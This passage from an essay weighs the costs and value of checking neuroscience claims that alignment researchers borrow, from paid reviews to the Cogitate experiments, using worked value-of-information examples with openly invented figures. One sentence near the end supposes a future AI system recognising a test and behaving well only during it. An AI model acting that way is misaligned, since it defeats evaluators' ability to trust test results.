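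In psychiatry, checks like these have taken many years and have not yet clearly benefited patients. They ruled out some bad measures, but a reliable measure can still be irrelevant to treatment, and finding out whether it is requires expensive trials. The checks are slow partly because people have to be recruited, paid and persuaded to return, and they remember the task when they do. A team studying neural networks can restore the same saved copy of a network before every test, so it could finish in days what took Zorowitz and colleagues two rounds of recruitment and several weeks of retesting.

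## What the checks cost and when they are worth it

The quickest check on a borrowed finding takes an hour of the author's own time. The most expensive one so far has taken seven years and about $5 million. Neither is worth doing if the author would carry on in the same way whatever the result, so the choice of check depends on the decision it could change as well as the time and money it takes.

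### Published prices and rough estimates

The Unjournal, a non-profit that pays experts to evaluate research in public, offers $200 to $400 per evaluation, including $100 for finishing promptly (*For prospective evaluators*). It aims for an average of $450 including prizes, but in August 2025 it cut the target to $350 because of "temporary funding concerns". It also pays at least $300 to the person who manages each project (*Evaluation manager process*). Two evaluations at $350 and one manager therefore cost about $1,000.

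An evaluation fee of $350 is low for expert work. The Scholarly Kitchen's *What's wrong with paying for peer review* (2021) points out that expert witnesses charge from about $300 an hour. At that rate, a 20-hour review of a long and complex article would cost $6,000. A reviewer who spent 20 hours on a $350 evaluation would earn $17.50 an hour, so she would be donating most of her time.

The cost of an expert panel depends largely on how many meetings it needs. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) compares five procedures used in health care. In the Sheffield framework, an experienced facilitator interviews each expert alone and then usually brings them all into one room to agree on an answer. The Medical Research Council's protocol has no group stage, and the organisers average the separate answers. One cancer study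 used only three experts and two rounds of questions.

*TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, by Cooke and Goossens, reviews 45 panels that used Cooke's classical model. A typical study starts with a rehearsal with one expert and a meeting of the whole panel. The organisers then question each expert alone for no more than half a day, since people tire after two hours. Each expert in these studies gave an average of about 129 judgements. An alignment researcher with three questions about the brain and ten calibration questions would need only 13 from each expert.

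Preparing and analysing a formal elicitation takes time. PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, warns in its guidance that the process can easily take months or years. Conservation projects rarely have the money for face-to-face meetings or a trained facilitator, according to Methods Blog's *Who to Trust?* (2018). Organisers can save money by running the IDEA protocol remotely, as in the five-week exercise on the Great Barrier Reef.

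New experiments cost far more. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which paid for the Cogitate experiments on consciousness, has committed $30 million to the wider programme. The foundation's *Accelerating Research on Consciousness* lists six workshops at which rival theorists looked for an experiment that would distinguish between their theories. Five led to funded projects 10 to 31 months later. The other compared integrated information theory (IIT) with a quantum theory of consciousness, and the participants could not find a suitable experiment.

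Cogitate's workshop took place in March 2018, and the foundation approved the money in May 2019. Reardon (2019), in *‘Outlandish’ competition seeks the brain’s source of consciousness*, reports a cost of $5 million for six laboratories and more than 500 planned participants, or about $10,000 per person. Ferrante and colleagues recall in an account of the project that the pandemic shut the laboratories in early 2020, and The New York Times reported that scanning began late that year. The consortium presented its results in June 2023, but *Nature* did not publish them until April 2025, eight months after the grant ended.

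A later project in the programme compares IIT with two theories based on the idea that the brain constantly predicts its sensations. Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Adversarial collaboration to test contrasting predictions from Integrated Information Theory* lists an award of $3,599,999 for three main experiments and their replications.

The table compares these costs with those of the other checks. Figures marked "est." are rough estimates, which value staff time at $50 an hour and rest on these assumptions:

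- The panel has eight members. Each gives a day of work at $100 to $300 an hour, and the organisers spend 200 hours on it.
- The registered report has 100 participants. Each receives $30 and takes up three hours of a researcher's time. Design, analysis and writing take another 800 hours.
- The many-laboratory replication is the size of the #EEGManyLabs study of the guessing game, with the same costs per participant. Each laboratory needs 100 hours to prepare, and central coordination and analysis take 1,600 hours.

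| Check | Money | Work | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature audit of one claim | est. $2,000 | est. 40 staff hours | est. 2 weeks |
| Informal consultation with three experts | est. $1,000 | est. 20 staff hours and 5 unpaid expert hours | est. 1 month |
| Two paid reviews | $1,000 at The Unjournal's rates | est. up to 40 expert hours | est. 1 to 2 months |
| Survey like the one on memory | About $6,000 in payments to respondents | 20 minutes per respondent | About 2 months to collect answers |
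| Panel of eight experts | est. $16,000 to $29,000 | est. 64 expert hours and 200 staff hours | 5 weeks for a quick remote panel, months or years for a full one |
| Registered report from one laboratory | est. $58,000 | est. 1,100 staff hours | est. 1 to 2 years |
| Replication in 13 laboratories | est. $210,000 | est. 4,000 staff hours | est. 2 to 4 years |
| IIT against predictive theories | $3.6 million | Three main experiments | Almost 5 years from workshop to planned end |
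| Cogitate | $5 million | Two experiments, 42 scientists | 7 years from workshop to publication of the first experiment |

The estimates for experiments could easily be wrong by a factor of two. They also apply only to laboratories that already have the equipment and people who know how to use it.

### When a review pays for itself

The value of information is the most someone should pay to learn something before making a decision. It equals how much better they can expect to do with the information than without it. Colson and Cooke similarly warn that, in expert panels, an uncertainty may not be worth quantifying if it has little effect on the decision.

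An example with invented figures shows how to calculate it. Suppose a team is considering a project that costs $200,000. The project will be worth $300,000 if a premise borrowed from neuroscience holds, and nothing if it doesn't. The team thinks the premise has a 70 per cent chance of holding, so without any check the expected gain is

0.7 × $300,000 − $200,000 = $10,000

The team could first pay for a review that flags 60 per cent of false premises and, by mistake, 10 per cent of true ones. There are four possible results:

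| | Premise true | Premise false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review flags the premise | 7% | 18% | 25% |
| Review passes the premise | 63% | 12% | 75% |

After a flag, the premise has only a 28 per cent chance of being true (0.07/0.25). The project would then be worth $84,000 on average, so the team should cancel it. After a pass, the chance is 84 per cent (0.63/0.75), and the team should go ahead. The expected gain with the review is

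0.63 × $300,000 − 0.75 × $200,000 = $39,000

The review is worth up to $29,000. It gives the team an 18 per cent chance of avoiding a $200,000 loss, which is worth $36,000 on average. But it also carries a 7 per cent chance that the team will cancel a project because of a mistaken flag and lose a $100,000 gain, which costs $7,000 on average.

A more confident team would get less from the same review. If the premise starts with a 95 per cent chance of being true, it still has a 76 per cent chance after the reviewer flags it. The project is then worth $228,000 on average, so the team should go ahead whatever the reviewer finds.

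| Initial probability that the premise holds | Expected gain without review | Expected gain with review | Value of the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $0 (no project) | $0 (no project) | $0 |
| 50% | $0 (no project) | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 70% | $10,000 | $39,000 | $29,000 |
| 90% | $70,000 | $73,000 | $3,000 |
| 95% | $85,000 | $85,000 | $0 |

The review has value only when the initial probability lies between about 47 and 92 per cent. An overconfident team that puts the probability at 95 per cent when the evidence supports 70 per cent will therefore turn down a review worth $29,000. Asking someone outside the team to estimate the initial probability would help avoid this mistake.

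Nobody knows what share of false premises a real review would catch. If this one caught only 30 per cent, it would still be worth $11,000, well above the $1,000 cost of two evaluations and a manager. A funder could measure the rate by sending reviewers a mix of open claims and claims that large replications have already settled. If the reviewers didn't recognise the settled claims, these would work like the calibration questions in Cooke's method.

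### Which check to use first

The prices and the example suggest the following order:

1. Test whether the premise is critical. If it isn't, no further check is worth paying for.
2. Audit the literature. An audit needs nobody else's cooperation, and it may show that the cited study never supported the claim.
3. Consult specialists about the wording that survives the audit. This costs no more than the audit, but it uses the time of people who shouldn't have to correct errors that a careful reader could have found.
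4. If the specialists disagree or are unsure, register a prediction or run a panel. Registration takes about a day and suits a claim that a forthcoming study will test. A panel makes more sense when no such study is coming or the decision can't wait for one.
5. Propose an experiment only if the dispute matters to many projects.

The team can stop checking as soon as the remaining doubt is too small to affect its decision. It may also skip a step. For example, an author who learns that a large replication will report next month should register a prediction at once, even if the audit is unfinished.

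The example also shows why experiments come last. A perfect check would raise the team's expected gain to 0.7 × $100,000 = $70,000, which is $60,000 more than it expects without one, so no experiment can be worth more than $60,000 to this project. It would take at least 60 such projects to justify an adversarial collaboration costing $3.6 million, and more if its result might be inconclusive, as Cogitate's was. It would take only four to justify the replication in 13 laboratories.

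These sums leave out the benefit to neuroscience. The foundation paid for Cogitate to learn about consciousness, and any use to people who write about AI is incidental. Alignment researchers may therefore do better to suggest an extra measurement to a laboratory already planning an experiment than to finance their own experiment.

The early stages of a large project can also be useful on their own. Liad Mudrik, one of Cogitate's leaders, said in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *COGITATE* (2025) that the project made theoretical progress before it collected any data, "by forcing the theories to specify their predictions". A workshop on dopamine could do the same at a small fraction of the cost of an experiment, and an alignment researcher could stop there if her conclusion was consistent with both theories.

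### Delay, goodwill and false assurance

The price of a check does not include the cost of delay. Suppose the project in the example loses $10,000 of its potential value for each month of delay, because AI systems are changing. The team goes ahead with a true premise 63 per cent of the time, so each month costs it $6,300 on average. A five-month delay costs $31,500, and the team would have done better without the review even if it had been free.

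The team could instead start work while the reviewer is reading. If it has spent $50,000 by the time a flag arrives, it loses that money in the 25 per cent of cases where it has to cancel, so the average loss is $12,500. The review is then worth $16,500, and the project is not delayed. For this project, starting early is better than waiting if the review takes more than about two months.

Experts' goodwill is also limited. The Unjournal's *Why pay evaluators (reviewers)?* cites a survey in which economists spent an average of 12 working days a year on refereeing, usually without pay, and the busiest tenth spent 25 or more. Neuroscientists may spend more or less. If 50 alignment teams asked the same 20 dopamine specialists for two hours each a year, every specialist would lose 100 hours, or about 12 more working days, and would soon stop answering.

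Paying specialists makes requests for their help fairer, and there is some evidence that it also gets journals faster reviews, but it doesn't create more specialists. Teams could reduce the number of requests by publishing the answers they receive, so that the next team to borrow the same finding can read them.

A check can do harm if people trust it too much. In the example, 16 per cent of the premises that pass the review are false (0.12/0.75). Suppose the team treats a pass as proof and agrees to spend $270,000 on the project instead of $200,000. With an 84 per cent chance of success, the project is worth $252,000 on average, so the team should expect to lose $18,000.

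A second review would be worth less than the first. Its value would be up to $10,800, provided the two reviewers' mistakes were independent.

A whole panel of experts can be wrong. One of the 45 panels that Cooke and Goossens review estimated how radioactive material moves through soil. All four experts did badly on the 31 calibration questions, which had known answers, and so did every way of combining their responses. The best explanation the organisers found was the small number of experts and bad luck. They discovered the failure only because they had asked these questions, which an ordinary review doesn't include.

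Readers may also assume that a passed check covers more than it does. A neuroscientist who accepts a sentence about dopamine has given no opinion on the transfer step. An essay that says "neuroscientists reviewed this argument" should say which sentences the reviewers saw and what they were asked.

### Who could pay

Grant-makers who support alignment research are the obvious candidates to pay for the cheaper checks. An audit and two paid reviews come to about $3,000, or 1.5 per cent of the cost of the example project. A grant-maker could offer this money to any applicant whose plan has a critical premise from neuroscience. It would also have some reason to take the results seriously, since ignoring them could mean paying for a project that fails.

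Journals are less likely to pay. Times Higher Education's *Can journals that pay peer reviewers succeed?* describes a journal that pays $100 per review out of its revenue, but much alignment research appears in blog posts that bring in no revenue. AI developers have plenty of money and could use the results, though they may also have a stake in what the reviewers conclude. A developer whose product relied on a claim about the brain shouldn't choose the claim's reviewers, but it could fund an independent body to choose them.

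Experiments that would help many projects raise a different problem, because each team gains only a little and would rather somebody else paid. A foundation can solve this by paying for them. The Center for Open Science's *New Grant in Consciousness Research with $1.125M to be Awarded* announced a fund that could serve as a model, for researchers who publish registered reports. The Templeton World Charity Foundation supplied the money, and the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, led the scheme in collaboration with a scientific society for the study of consciousness. At the estimated cost in the table, $1.125 million would cover about 19 single-laboratory studies.

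A funder that pays for many checks can also find out whether they work. The Templeton foundation awarded $139,692 for a Study of the Formation, Practice, and Effect of Adversarial Collaboration, less than 0.5% of its $30 million commitment. A similar study of paid reviews could measure the share of false premises that reviewers catch.

### The case for testing AI systems instead

Some alignment researchers may think that checking neuroscience claims is not worth the time, because they can test AI systems directly. For example, they can train a network on rewards and see whether it comes to pursue the reward itself. The result would bear on the conclusion about AI without depending on a study of mice, an interpretation of that study and the transfer of its findings to AI. Researchers could get an answer in days, and reading about dopamine leaves them less time to study AI systems.

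The principles of expert elicitation give this view some support. Cooke and Goossens say that expert judgement is for quantities that nobody can measure in practice, and that nobody would use it to find the speed of light. By this standard, asking a panel of neuroscientists is the wrong way to predict how a model will behave when anyone can run it.

Suppose the team in the invented project can test its idea on a small model for $5,000, and the test exposes 90 per cent of false premises and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of true ones. The test is worth $50,500 before subtracting its price, compared with $29,000 for the review. A pass would raise the probability that the premise holds to about 96 per cent, and a failure would lower it to about 11 per cent. The review could not change the team's decision after either result, so it would add no value.

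This argument is mostly right for claims about existing systems. An author who can run a cheap and informative experiment on a model should do that before paying anyone to discuss the neuroscience. If the experiment is expensive, an audit may still be worthwhile, because it can show that the idea behind the experiment came from a misquotation.

Many borrowed findings, however, support claims about systems that don't exist yet. A small model may lack the abilities that would make a future system behave differently, such as understanding its own training. A more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. Other claims are about people. A developer who wants an AI to form values as humans do needs to know how humans form them, and no experiment on a language model can settle that.

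In these cases the test is less informative. Suppose it exposes only 30 per cent of premises that are false of future systems and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of true ones. A premise that passes then has a 73 per cent chance of being true, and the review is again worth about $25,000. That value assumes the review is as good as before, which may be generous, since a neuroscientist can't observe future systems either. She can only say whether evidence about the brain gives a reason to expect a certain behaviour from them.

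The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how well tests on today's models predict the behaviour of later ones. Researchers can partly measure this by repeating old tests on new models and counting how often the results change. If the results rarely change, alignment researchers should spend more on testing AI systems and less on checking neuroscience. Frequent changes would make indirect evidence from the brain more important, and therefore make it more important to check that evidence.
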